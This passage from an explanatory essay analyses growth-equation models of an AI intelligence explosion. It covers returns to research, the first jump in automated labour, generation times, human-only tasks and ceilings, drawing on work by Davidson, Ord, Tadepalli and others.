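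The argument in words establishes a conditional. If AI systems can do the work of designing AI, if each round of improvement makes the next one at least as large, and if this continues for enough rounds without a defeater, then machines will end up far beyond human ability. How soon depends on the length of a round. Good thought the second condition too obvious to mention, but his critics have good reason to doubt it. The meanings of "intelligence" and "design" don't determine whether a gain of 10% leads to another of 12% or of 5%. Yudkowsky, who is as convinced as anyone that an explosion is possible, proposed that each side write down its curve of returns and say which historical observations would refute it.

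## Growth equations: when a feedback loop speeds up or dies out

In 1995, the American economist Charles Jones published an equation for curves of this kind to describe how research improves technology across a whole economy. Most recent models of an intelligence explosion use his equation with AI systems in place of some or all of the researchers.

### The standard model

Let A stand for the quality of AI software and E for the amount of research labour that goes into improving it. Leaving out a constant that only sets the units, Chan and colleagues write the speed of improvement as

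dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where dA/dt is the amount by which software quality rises per unit of time. Almost everything depends on the two Greek letters.

λ (lambda) is the return to having more researchers at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers improve software twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they improve it only about 1.5 times as fast, because they duplicate some of one another's work. Economists call this "stepping on toes".

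β (beta) is how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, A^(−β) × E^λ. If β is positive and the number of researchers stays the same, this rate falls as software improves. With β at 1, each doubling of software quality halves it, so a team that needed one year for the first doubling needs two years for the next and four for the one after.

A company that wants steady percentage growth therefore has to keep hiring. The ratio r = λ/β is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research effort, when effort grows at a steady rate. If r is one half, the company must quadruple its research workforce to double software quality.

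With a fixed workforce, progress accelerates only if β is negative, that is, if each discovery makes the next one easier. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, trace this condition to the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, whose work on AI and growth started much of this literature. The condition looks hard to meet, since discoveries in farming and computer chips have become harder over time.

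Full automation removes the need to hire. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and better software lets the same chips run proportionally more of them. E then rises in step with A, and replacing E with a multiple of A gives

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

where c is a constant. The percentage growth rate is now c × A^(λ−β). Each doubling of software quality doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also makes the remaining ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. The growth rate rises if λ is larger than β, or in other words if r is above 1.

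The table shows what happens when r is below, at and above this threshold. In each case λ is 1, the first doubling takes six months, and ten doublings improve software about a thousandfold.

| r | β | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 28.5 months | 12.3 years | Progress keeps slowing but never stops |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 5 years | Software keeps doubling every six months |
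| 1.25 | 0.8 | 1.7 months | 2.9 years | Software quality reaches infinity about a year later |

A feedback loop that dies out can still produce large gains first. With r at 0.8, AI software gets a thousand times better in about twelve years with no human researchers and no new chips. Economists call the middle case a knife-edge because the smallest change in either parameter turns it into one of the other cases. The infinity in the last row is a property of the equation. In practice, r would have to fall below 1 at some point as software approached its physical limits.

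In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord uses r for the exponent 1+λ−β instead of the ratio λ/β. Both are above 1 in exactly the same cases, but their values usually differ. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, for example, the ratio is 1.2 and the exponent is 1.05. The two are equal when β is 1, which makes them easy to confuse. Below, r always means the ratio.

### The first jump in labour

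The equation describes what happens after AI systems have taken over the research. The switch to AI researchers would itself increase the amount of research labour, perhaps enormously, because a company could run many of them on its existing chips.

Chan and colleagues get their figure of at least millions of researchers by counting tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model produces one at a time. OpenAI alone has enough inference compute to generate on the order of 10^13 tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of about 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by this average gives about 20 million researcher-equivalents. They allow for an error of about a factor of ten in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

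This calculation assumes that an expert-level AI researcher would cost no more to run than today's models. If it needed a hundred times as many tokens to do a day's work, the estimate would fall to 200,000. The calculation also assumes that all of OpenAI's capacity would go to running AI researchers, leaving none for customers.

Suppose a company with 2,000 researchers gets the equivalent of 20 million, a ten-thousandfold increase. Research would go ten thousand times as fast if λ is 1, but about 250 times as fast if λ is 0.6.

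Davidson and Houlden expect much less, because AI researchers would still have to share a fixed supply of computing power for experiments. In their equation, research input is L^α × C^(1−α), where L is labour and C is experimental compute. Their typical value for α is 0.5, so with compute fixed, the exponent on labour is λ × α, or 0.3. The ten-thousandfold increase then speeds up research only about 16 times. The equation still assumes that enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute, which researchers dispute.

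Davidson and Houlden start from a smaller increase, a 900-fold rise in labour. They imagine AI systems that replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress only 2.8 times (30^0.3), because they duplicate one another's work. Thinking 30 times as fast avoids this duplication, but researchers still have to wait for experiments, so it speeds up progress by another 5.5 times (30^0.5). Together these make software progress about 15 times as fast.

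Davidson and Houlden compared this figure with several other estimates. Five AI researchers who considered the same scenario expected overall AI progress to be 2 to 20 times as fast, with an average of 5. Davidson and Houlden converted that average to a tenfold speed-up for software alone. In their simulations, they used a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8. They chose a cautious range partly because weaker AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements before the takeover was complete.

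### Ten times the pace in seventeen months

After this jump, the loop's behavior depends on λ and β. In an example from Chan and colleagues, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, the averages of estimates for three areas of AI research. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long.

They start from a recent estimate that software improvements double training efficiency every 4.5 months. The later doublings take about 3.4 months, 2.6 months, 2 months and so on. The growth rate has risen tenfold after about 8.5 doublings, which Chan and colleagues round up to nine so that they can add up the series:

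4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Software would be several hundred times better than at the start.

The example is conservative in one way, because it assumes that the first doubling takes as long under full automation as it does with human researchers. If full automation immediately made progress eight times as fast, as in Davidson and Houlden's median case, progress would reach ten times today's pace only about two weeks later.

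It is much less cautious about λ. According to Ord, λ is at most 1 in the standard model, since a value above 1 means that researchers working at the same time help one another more than they get in one another's way. This may happen in a small, young field, but it can't happen in a workforce of millions. With λ at 1.4, a ten-thousandfold increase in researchers would make progress about 400,000 times as fast on the first day.

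To test the conclusion, we can lower λ to 1 while keeping r at 1.39, which requires β to fall to about 0.72. Each doubling then takes about 82% as long as the last, and progress reaches ten times its starting pace after about 23 months instead of 17. The conclusion still holds fairly well, though the extra six months could matter to anyone trying to prepare.

A larger change to λ slows the acceleration far more. With Davidson and Houlden's typical value of 0.3 in place of 1, and r still at 1.39, each doubling takes 94% as long as the last. The tenfold speed-up then takes about six years and requires forty doublings, which would make software roughly a trillion times better. r determines whether progress speeds up, but a company could have an r well above 1 and still see only a gentle acceleration. Published debates often focus on r alone, but estimating how much warning people would get also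 requires λ.

The example also ends close to the point where the equation breaks down. Whenever r is above 1, the growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after nine-tenths of the time it takes the equation to reach infinity. In this example, the tenfold mark comes at 17 months and infinity at about 19. Seventeen months is therefore a reasonable illustration of how quickly the loop could speed up, but a forecast would need to account for what slows the loop down.

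### How far and how fast an explosion could go

In a 2025 paper for Forethought, a research organisation, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson conclude that progress would plausibly accelerate once AI systems did all the research. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) reports Eth and Davidson's reasonable range for r as 0.5 to 2, after allowing for the compute that experiments need. That range includes values at which the loop fades and values at which it accelerates strongly.

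Davidson and Houlden then ask how much progress an explosion would produce before it ended. Their simulations combine the first jump with values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They assume that software can improve by between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) before it reaches a ceiling, and they lower r steadily to zero at that ceiling. They hold compute constant and allow no pauses for people to check what the AI systems are doing.

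Davidson and Houlden find a roughly 60% chance that the explosion compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a roughly 20% chance that it compresses more than ten. It took about three years to get from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT, and another three to get to OpenAI's reasoning model o3. They consider thirty years of progress in one year out of reach without a completely new approach to AI.

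These are years of overall AI progress, and Davidson and Houlden attribute only half of recent progress to software. With compute fixed, all progress must come from software, so fitting three years of AI progress into one requires software to improve six times as fast as it recently has. The median first jump is already eightfold, so how much of the result comes from the feedback loop?

One can check this by assuming the jump happens and the pace then stays constant, with no ceiling. The chance of three years' progress in one year is then the chance that the jump is at least sixfold. Davidson and Houlden spread the probability evenly over each doubling between 2 and 32, which makes that chance 60%. The table shows the same calculation for their other results.

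| AI progress | Compressed into | Davidson and Houlden's estimate | If the pace stayed constant after the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 1 year | About 60% | 60% |
| At least 3 years | 4 months | About 40% | 21% |
| At least 10 years | 1 year | About 20% | 17% |
| At least 10 years | 4 months | About 10% | 0% |

The chances over a full year would be almost the same if the loop never accelerated. The loop matters much more for the fastest outcomes, especially ten years of progress in four months, which no jump in their range could produce alone. In their median case, with r at 1.2 and a labour exponent of 0.3, each doubling at first takes 97% as long as the one before. Even if r never declined, a thousandfold improvement in software would raise the pace by only about 40%.

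An r below 1 would therefore rule out self-sustaining acceleration, but years of progress could still arrive within months if the first jump were large. The 60% figure depends mostly on a guess about that jump. Davidson and Houlden are open about how much guesswork they used and describe the model as a "back-of-the-envelope calculation".

The chance that progress accelerates after the jump is also about 60% in their model. This follows directly from the range they chose for r, because they give each doubling within it equal probability, which puts about 58% of the probability above 1. The range runs from a third of the median to three times the median, which is suitably wide, but a slightly lower median would reduce the chance of acceleration to about 50%.

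Their picture of where an explosion might lead is even more speculative. Using guesses by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, they consider what a millionfold increase in effective compute would do. Effective compute combines the amount of hardware with how well software uses it. It has recently grown about tenfold a year, so a millionfold increase would be six years of progress at that rate. A company that began with 30,000 AI researchers, each as good as a top expert and thinking 30 times as fast as a human, might end up with 30 million superhuman ones, each thinking 120 times as fast as a human.

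In reality, compute would probably keep growing, which would raise all these figures. But Davidson and Houlden assume that progress follows smooth trends, so their simulations leave out the possibility that current methods run into trouble soon after AI systems take over the research.

### Slower loops through chips and the economy

AI could increase the supply of AI researchers by improving software, designing better chips and, together with robots, building more chips. In their research note, Davidson and colleagues estimate the chance that each feedback loop could sustain acceleration without help at about 50% for software, about 65% for chip design and about 80% for chip production. These estimates leave out regulation and other ways people might slow the process.

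Davidson and colleagues think research effort has produced better returns in chip design than in software. This order may seem surprising, since people usually expect software to improve fastest. They put r for chip design at about 4, then lower it by an unspecified amount because current chips are approaching fundamental limits. Better chips also let a company both run more AI researchers and train more capable ones.

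Davidson and colleagues' argument for chip production is simpler. If robots do all the work of building robots, chip factories and everything these require, then twice as many robots can build twice as much. That is enough for r to equal 1, and any improvement in the robots raises r further. Scarce raw materials could lower r, although Davidson and colleagues argue that innovation has historically more than made up for such shortages. The argument seems right for a fully automated supply chain, but it depends on the assumption that machines can do all the physical work.

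Loops that could not sustain acceleration alone can do so together. If each doubling of research effort doubles software quality 0.7 times and chip quality 0.5 times, the supply of AI researchers doubles about 1.2 times, because it depends on both, and progress accelerates. Davidson and colleagues add the values of r in this way and put the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip design together, and about 90% when chip production is included.

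These higher probabilities don't measure how quickly change would come. A loop through hardware could have a high r and still take many years to produce a dramatic change, because new chips can't be made until factories are ready. The loop therefore makes an eventual acceleration more likely but does little to raise the chance of a sudden one.

The widest loop goes through the whole economy. If AI raises output, people can spend more on research and computing power, which improves AI and raises output again. This could happen even without automated research. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, expect that fully automating production would by itself have a dramatic effect on growth, because machines could then make more machines.

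*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models both research and spending. Discoveries in one sector make research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh diminishing returns. In one simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and only 5% automation in other sectors led to singular growth within six years.

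The six-year figure marks when the equations break down, so it is a poor guide to when anything would happen. The more useful result is that an explosion does not require an r above 1 in software research if the rest of the economy can make up the difference. Evidence that the software loop is too weak would count heavily against an explosion within months, but less against one that takes years and draws in other industries.

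Cunningham and colleagues give a general rule for adding up such effects. They measure each link in a loop by its elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. They multiply the elasticities of a loop's links to find its strength, then add the strengths of all the loops through which better algorithms lead to faster improvements in algorithms. If the total is above 1, progress accelerates without any growth in outside inputs.

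For example, suppose that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency makes AI systems 0.5% more capable, and that a 1% gain in capability speeds up research by 0.8%. This loop has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If existing algorithms also help researchers directly, with a strength of 0.3, the total is 0.7 and progress slows down. Another loop with a strength of 0.4, perhaps through larger research budgets, would bring the total to 1.1. Because the links in a loop multiply, a bottleneck in one link can reduce the whole loop to zero. This would happen if more capable AI systems no longer sped up research because every experiment had to wait for an available chip.

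### More researchers or better ones?

The standard model represents software quality with a single number, A, and it is not obvious what A should measure. The most convenient choice is how many AI researchers a given set of chips can run, because the workforce then grows in proportion to A, as the equation requires.

Ord points out that a model of this kind describes an explosion in efficiency, or more precisely in labour, rather than in intelligence. The researchers become more numerous but never more intelligent. Good's argument was about machines that design more intelligent machines, and most of the effects people hope for or fear would come from such machines.

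Ord nevertheless thinks the model could serve as a kind of lower bound, because at every stage the AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent, and would presumably do so whenever that was more useful than making themselves cheaper to run. This is a good argument if the model is right about the value of extra labour, but if millions of additional researchers of the same quality achieve little, the lower bound is too high.

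Tadepalli gives a reason to doubt their value. In the standard model, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one, so some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli reasonably finds this implausible. If a problem requires an idea that none of the students would have, hiring more of them does not help.

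This objection means that the model overvalues gains in efficiency and undervalues gains in capability, since one better system might achieve what a million cheaper ones could not. Chan and colleagues say that capability gains might therefore expand the research workforce by more than their equation allows.

Chan and colleagues also describe a version of the model in which A measures training efficiency. Better training methods let a company create a more capable system with the same compute, and they assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion. They call this assumption "potentially questionable". The assumption matters because existing estimates of r for AI research use training efficiency, while the size of the automated workforce depends most directly on how much compute the finished systems need to run. Nobody knows whether the returns to research are similar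 for training efficiency and running efficiency.

Even unlimited efficiency might not produce a mind that is better than humans at everything. Ord notes that much recent progress has come from training AI systems on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. More computing power may not help much where no such check exists. If the quantity described by these growth models exploded, AI systems could provide vast amounts of labour but still have weaknesses in judgement.

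The equation also assumes that the speed of improvement depends on A raised to some power, so any growth faster than exponential becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord shows that this does not hold for other plausible equations. Suppose each AI researcher's productivity rises in proportion to the logarithm of the workforce's size. The speed of improvement is then proportional to A × log A, and A grows faster than any exponential but remains finite at every date. A company that saw its software improve by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after could not conclude that it was heading for a singularity in the mathematical sense.

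Economists have also tested these equations mainly on technologies that improve by a few per cent a year, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. Software that doubles every 4.5 months improves by more than 500% a year, even before the feedback loop accelerates. At such speeds, problems that people must solve one after another may matter much more than they did in the industries economists studied.

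## Models with limits: slow cycles, human-only tasks and ceilings

The standard equation treats AI progress as continuous, so each small improvement in the software immediately improves the AI systems doing the research. Real development has a delay, because somebody has to find an improvement, test it, build it into a new model and put that model to work before it can help with the next improvement. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. He argues that singular growth depends more on shortening this time than on getting a larger improvement from each round.

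### Growth in rounds

Ord gives the example of a microphone near a loudspeaker. A sound enters the microphone, comes out of the speaker louder and travels back through the air to the microphone. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, which are short enough for a smooth curve to approximate them well. In AI development, a step can take months or years, so a smooth curve becomes misleading.

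A continuous model is most misleading when growth is very fast. If software improves at a rate equal to the square of its own quality, dA/dt = A², then software that starts with a quality of 2 reaches infinity after half a unit of time. If the same improvement comes in rounds of fixed length, quality rises from 2 to 6, then to 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. Each round adds a finite amount, and only a finite number of rounds fit into any period, so no rate of improvement can produce singular growth.

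This limit does not apply to Solomonoff's speed explosion because each round takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many rounds fit into four years. The table compares his series with four others that also begin with a two-year round.

| Length of the rounds | Time for 10 rounds | Time for 100 rounds | Time for 1,000 rounds | Infinitely many rounds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 years | 20 years | 200 years | 2,000 years | Never |
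| 2 years divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on | 5.9 years | 10.4 years | 15 years | Never |
| 2 years divided by 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on | 3.1 years | 3.3 years | 3.3 years | After 3.3 years |
| Halving each time (Solomonoff) | 4 years | 4 years | 4 years | After 4 years |
| Halving each time, but never below one month | 4.3 years | 11.8 years | 87 years | Never |

In the second row, the rounds shrink towards zero, but too slowly for their total length to be finite. Ord proves that a quantity growing in rounds reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if the rounds take a finite total time and produce an infinite total gain.

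Easily meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. If the rounds shorten as in the second row, there is no singularity even if each round multiplies A by 2 to the power of A. If they shorten only slightly faster, quality can reach infinity even if successive rounds add only 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

The roboticist Hans Moravec worked out much of this in 1999 and 2003, in models where machines design their successors. If the tenth generation is ten times as fast as the first and the hundredth is a hundred times as fast, the rounds shrink as in the second row and nothing becomes infinite. If the tenth is a hundred times as fast and the hundredth ten thousand times, the rounds shrink as in the third row and the model has a singularity. Moravec's machines can therefore reach a singularity without doubling in speed every generation, which Solomonoff's must do.

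The last row is the most realistic, because almost any process has some minimum duration. Ord considers it highly unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. In Solomonoff's loop, for example, engineers can't produce a new kind of chip as fast as they can think of one.

Growth can be very fast without ever becoming infinite. If software doubles in quality every month, it becomes about 4,000 times better in a year. Ord warns that even a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the growth curve, would bring many of the same dangers. His theorem is therefore a strong objection to forecasts that growth will become infinite on a particular date, but a weak one to the idea that years of progress could happen within months.

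It also changes how to interpret a company's growth figures. If the monthly gains of 10%, 20% and 30% in Ord's example kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the software would be about 310 times better after a year and about 80 million times better after two. Someone who fitted the standard equation to the first three months would predict that quality becomes infinite on some date, but it would stay finite.

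A shrinking doubling time is no better a warning of singular growth, because it depends on both the length of each round and the size of the gain. In this example, the doubling time falls from about seven months towards zero even if every round takes a month.

### How short can a round get?

How long an improvement takes depends on what the AI system is improving. Ord's examples range from seconds to decades. An AI agent can rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. Improving pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, takes months. Developing a successor to the technique that prints today's most advanced chips could take decades.

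The fastest improvement loops probably stop producing gains soonest because they change so little. An agent that keeps rewriting its scaffold still uses the same model, and better instructions can improve that model's performance only so far.

According to Chan and colleagues, training runs for leading models can last three months or more. In their own example, the pace of progress rises tenfold in 17 months. The last four of the example's nine doublings take about three months in total, as long as a single training run. The example therefore works only if most improvements can speed up research without waiting for a company to train a new model from scratch.

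Chan and colleagues suggest two ways around long training runs. A company could keep improving the same model after its main training, or it could use more efficient training to reach a given level of ability sooner. They say it is unclear how much either would help. The second also involves a trade-off, since a company that uses an efficiency gain to halve its training time can't use the same gain to train a more capable model. Improvements in the code that runs a finished model don't require a new training run, so they let a company run more AI researchers immediately. Long training runs are therefore a greater obstacle to making AI researchers more intelligent than to increasing their number.

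Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds a delay to a continuous model. He takes the ratio of how much a small gain in AI's research ability helps later research to how much harder the next gain becomes. If the ratio is above one, the effect of the gain grows with each development cycle. More researchers and chips can speed up this growth, but only up to a limit set by the delay. With a ratio of 2 and a six-month delay, the effect can at most double every six months, however much a company spends.

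Burtsev has no measurements of this ratio, and he uses a six-month delay in his main scenarios only because it seems plausible. His model is therefore more useful for showing the effect of the delay than for predicting how fast AI will improve. The model also implies that a loop that has just become self-amplifying may look like ordinary progress for some time.

Ord combines these limits into a likely course for an explosion:

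1. At first, humans do the research, and AI improves exponentially at human speed.
2. AI systems take over more and more of the work. Rounds get shorter, so the percentage growth rate rises.
3. Rounds reach their minimum length. Growth is exponential again, but at machine speed.
4. AI systems approach some ceiling, and their improvement levels off.

The standard equation might fit the second stage very well and then fail badly in the third. Ord assumes here that each round multiplies ability by the same factor. If each round added a fixed amount, growth in the third stage would be linear. He finds constant multiplication plausible, but there are no observations of fully automated research to support it.

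### Tasks that only people can do

Until research is fully automated, the need for human work can also slow the loop. Tadepalli models AI research as a large collection of tasks, of which AI systems can do a growing share and people do the rest. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less work on another. If the elasticity is zero, extra work on one task can't make up for a shortage on another. If it is 1 or more, enough AI labour on the automated tasks could overcome any shortage of people on the others.

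Tadepalli thinks the true value lies between these extremes. He shows that even with unlimited AI labour, research capacity cannot exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

where L is the number of human researchers, α is the share of tasks that AI can do and σ is the elasticity. The table uses this formula to work out the largest possible increase over a team with no AI.

| Share of tasks automated | Elasticity 0 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.61 |
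|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | About 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | About 130,000 times |

With an elasticity of zero, automating 90% of tasks gives the same tenfold limit as Thorstad's bottleneck, because a company can at most move all its people to the remaining tenth of the tasks. With some substitution, it can also use abundant AI work to make up for scarce human work. For example, it might test a thousand mediocre ideas because it has too few people to pick out the ten best.

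Tadepalli takes his central value, 0.61, from a model of AI automation by the research organisation Epoch AI. It is based on estimates of how well machines replace workers across the economy, and Tadepalli says that nobody has estimated it for AI research. His range runs from 0 to 0.83, so at 90% automation the limit could be anywhere from ten times to about 760,000 times. That range is too wide to show whether the last tenth of the work would prevent an explosion.

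Duplicated work reduces the effect on the pace of progress. If λ is 0.6, a 370-fold increase makes progress about 35 times as fast, and a tenfold increase makes it only 4 times as fast.

### Why efficiency and capability must both improve

In Tadepalli's model, progress keeps accelerating only if the supply of AI labour and the limit set by human-only tasks each more than double whenever cumulative research effort doubles. Both must grow this fast because, over time, research capacity grows only as fast as the slower of the two. The supply of AI labour depends on how efficiently AI systems run, while the limit rises as AI systems become able to do more of the human-only tasks.

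If efficiency improves enough but capability doesn't, the company can run more and more AI researchers, but they have to wait for people to finish the tasks that AI can't do. If capability improves enough but efficiency doesn't, the company has to spread the same computing power over more tasks, and its AI workforce stays about the same size while new ideas get harder to find.

Most earlier models start from full automation. In Tadepalli's model, the share of tasks that only humans can do never reaches zero, but progress can still accelerate if that share shrinks fast enough. The model is continuous, and whenever both conditions hold, software quality reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord's objection about the length of rounds also applies to this infinity, so the result is better read as a condition for acceleration.

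Tadepalli then uses recent AI progress to estimate both returns. The efficiency return is the r of the standard model, measured by how cheaply AI systems run at a fixed level of performance. Combining four published estimates, he finds that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the logarithmic growth rates is 1.07.

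The capability return needs a longer calculation because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli starts with the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has measured on a set of mostly software tasks. Since 2023, the horizon at a 50% success rate has doubled about every 131 days. He uses how long people took on these tasks to estimate how research hours divide between short and long tasks. By this estimate, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human-only work. He counts only the 46% of the horizon's growth attributed to better software rather than more training compute, and arrives at a return of 3.45.

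To allow for uncertainty, he ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the inputs.

| Condition | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations in which it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return above 1 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return above 1 | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both above 1 (explosion) | | | 49% |

Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The figure depends on the input ranges he chose to cover published evidence, which is often weak. He is more confident in his finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Its return is the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations. No explosion occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but one occurs in 85% of the fifth with the fastest growth.

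The four estimates behind the efficiency return disagree widely. One, based on the falling price of running AI models, would give a return of about 1.4 by itself. Another comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who found that most efficiency gains in language models between 2012 and 2023 came from changes that help more as training runs get larger. Without those changes, efficiency rose only 2.6-fold in eleven years, which would imply a return of about 0.1. Tadepalli gives this estimate a weight of one-sixth, but it may deserve more, since a software-driven explosion would have to happen without larger training runs.

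The safer-looking capability return depends heavily on a few long tasks. Tadepalli's central estimate of how work divides between short and long tasks uses only the 15 tasks in METR's set that took people more than four hours. If he had included every task that took more than one hour, the capability return would have been about 1.4 instead of 3.45. If he had also set the elasticity to zero, it would have been about 0.5, too low for an explosion.

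If the horizon kept growing at its recent pace, about 92% of the remaining human-only work would disappear every year, according to the calculation. This estimate also calls for caution because it is inferred from tests with automatic scoring and clearly defined goals, while much of research consists of deciding what the goal should be.

Tadepalli's model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and for training new models, though it includes the compute that runs AI researchers. He calls experimental compute one of the biggest potential bottlenecks, and economists disagree about how serious it is. Other omissions could make an explosion more likely. The model can't describe fully automated research. If AI systems became far better than any person at choosing what to investigate, that would appear in the model only as greater efficiency on that task.

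### Data and answers that a computer can check

A shortage of training data could also slow AI progress. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People can write demonstrations for AI systems to copy, but they may struggle to produce useful ones for a system that is already better than they are.

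Developers can partly avoid this shortage by training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, because a model can then learn from its own successful attempts without new human writing. AI research suits this method fairly well, because an AI system can change a training program, run it and see whether the result improves. In biology, it may have to wait for an experiment on living cells, which is slower and more expensive and gives noisier results.

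A shortage of data is therefore more likely to make an explosion uneven than to prevent one. Ord adds that existing data contain little of the knowledge that people never put into words or that depends on a particular setting. For example, an engineer may know from long experience that a machine sounds wrong without being able to explain how.

Even in AI research, only some results can be checked automatically. A computer can measure whether a small model has improved, but it may take years to learn whether a new line of research was worth starting. If progress comes to depend on such judgements, the self-improvement loop could slow down despite plenty of automatic feedback on smaller questions.

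### Where growth would stop

In the standard equation, diminishing returns can slow progress but never stop it. A ceiling has to be added separately. The simplest way is the equation for logistic growth, which Ord writes as exponential growth minus a term that starts small:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

Here K is the ceiling and k is the growth rate when software is far below it. At 1% of the ceiling, software still improves at 99% of its original percentage rate. The rate has fallen by half at 50% of the ceiling and by nine-tenths at 90%. Getting from 1% to 50% takes less than seven of the original doubling times. If software were doubling every month, its developers might see almost no sign of the ceiling until about half a year before it halved the growth rate.

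Ord describes several possible ceilings. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn new facts, could lose a game stacked against it, and could not predict every chaotic system. Limited resources set a lower ceiling. The solar system has one of the galaxy's about 200 billion stars, so a mind that needed the energy of many stars would have to wait a very long time for it.

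Progress could hit other ceilings much sooner. The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best possible computer, and the best possible neural network may be far from the best way to use that computer. Training data may run out first, or the first AI system to start the loop may have some weakness that its successors never overcome.

The feedback loop therefore does not support the further assumption, made by some writers, that an explosion would end in near-perfect rationality. Explosions that began with different methods might also end at different levels. These arguments do not establish how far the lowest ceiling is above human ability.

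A ceiling may not be permanent. In Burtsev's model, research gets harder as AI approaches the limit of its current methods, until the loop can no longer amplify its own gains. A new kind of AI could raise the limit and start the loop again. Progress might come in bursts, with slower periods in between while researchers look for the next method. The length of those periods would depend partly on whether AI systems are good at finding new methods, which growth equations can't determine.

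### When infinity means 100%

The apparent shape of growth also depends on the measure, as it did with Felten's chess ratings. If a measure of AI ability grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, even though both describe the same AI systems.

Singular growth is less sensitive to the choice of scale. Super-exponential growth can disappear on a logarithmic scale, but a true singularity remains, because if a quantity goes to infinity at a certain date, so does its logarithm. This makes a singularity easier to define than an acceleration, even though it is much less likely to happen.

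Other changes of scale can remove the singularity. An AI system that does hour-long tasks and fails at one in ten works for about ten hours between failures. If it fails at one in a hundred, it works for about a hundred hours, and at one in a thousand, for about a thousand. If the system became perfect, a graph of its working hours between failures would rise to infinity that day, while a graph of its success rate would pass 90%, 99% and 99.9% and reach 100%.

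Physicists faced a similar problem with black holes. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description had a singularity at the event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can escape. Physicists took decades to establish that this singularity came only from his choice of coordinates, while the one at the centre remains in any coordinates.

METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like the time between failures. An infinite horizon would mean that an AI system never failed at the kinds of task in METR's tests, however long they were. The system could still lack creativity, need far more examples than a person to learn something new, or use much more computing power than another system that does the same tasks. In Tadepalli's calculation, an infinite horizon means only that AI can do all of the research tasks. The speed of research would then depend on the number of AI researchers, the compute for their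 experiments and the difficulty of the remaining ideas.

Even with a good measure, a few years of data could not settle whether growth will become singular. Slow growth can be followed by much faster growth, and a loop that looks explosive can reach its minimum round length the next year. Measurements of AI are also rough, while the models' behaviour changes sharply at the threshold. Ord would still count returns above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and below 1 as some evidence against it. He also suggests tracking whether returns are rising or falling, and having AI companies report how long their development rounds take.

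## What evolution, economic growth and computer chips suggest

No AI system yet does all of its own research, so nobody can observe the closed loop. Many writers look instead for a past parallel to an intelligence explosion, but they disagree about which one fits. Kurzweil chose Moore's law and Hanson chose the arrival of farming. Yudkowsky mentions an online critic who chose "beliefs in coming of a new world", a category with "a 0% success rate".

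Yudkowsky objects that past cases are a good guide only when the new case is much like them. Last year's Christmas shopping is a good guide to this year's, but when different people find different comparisons obvious, the new case is probably too unlike any of them. The warning also applies to his own favourite comparison, human evolution, although he uses it to work out causes, not to predict the result. The other comparisons can be useful in the same way, because each contains part of the feedback loop, even though none resembles a whole intelligence explosion.

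### Human brains

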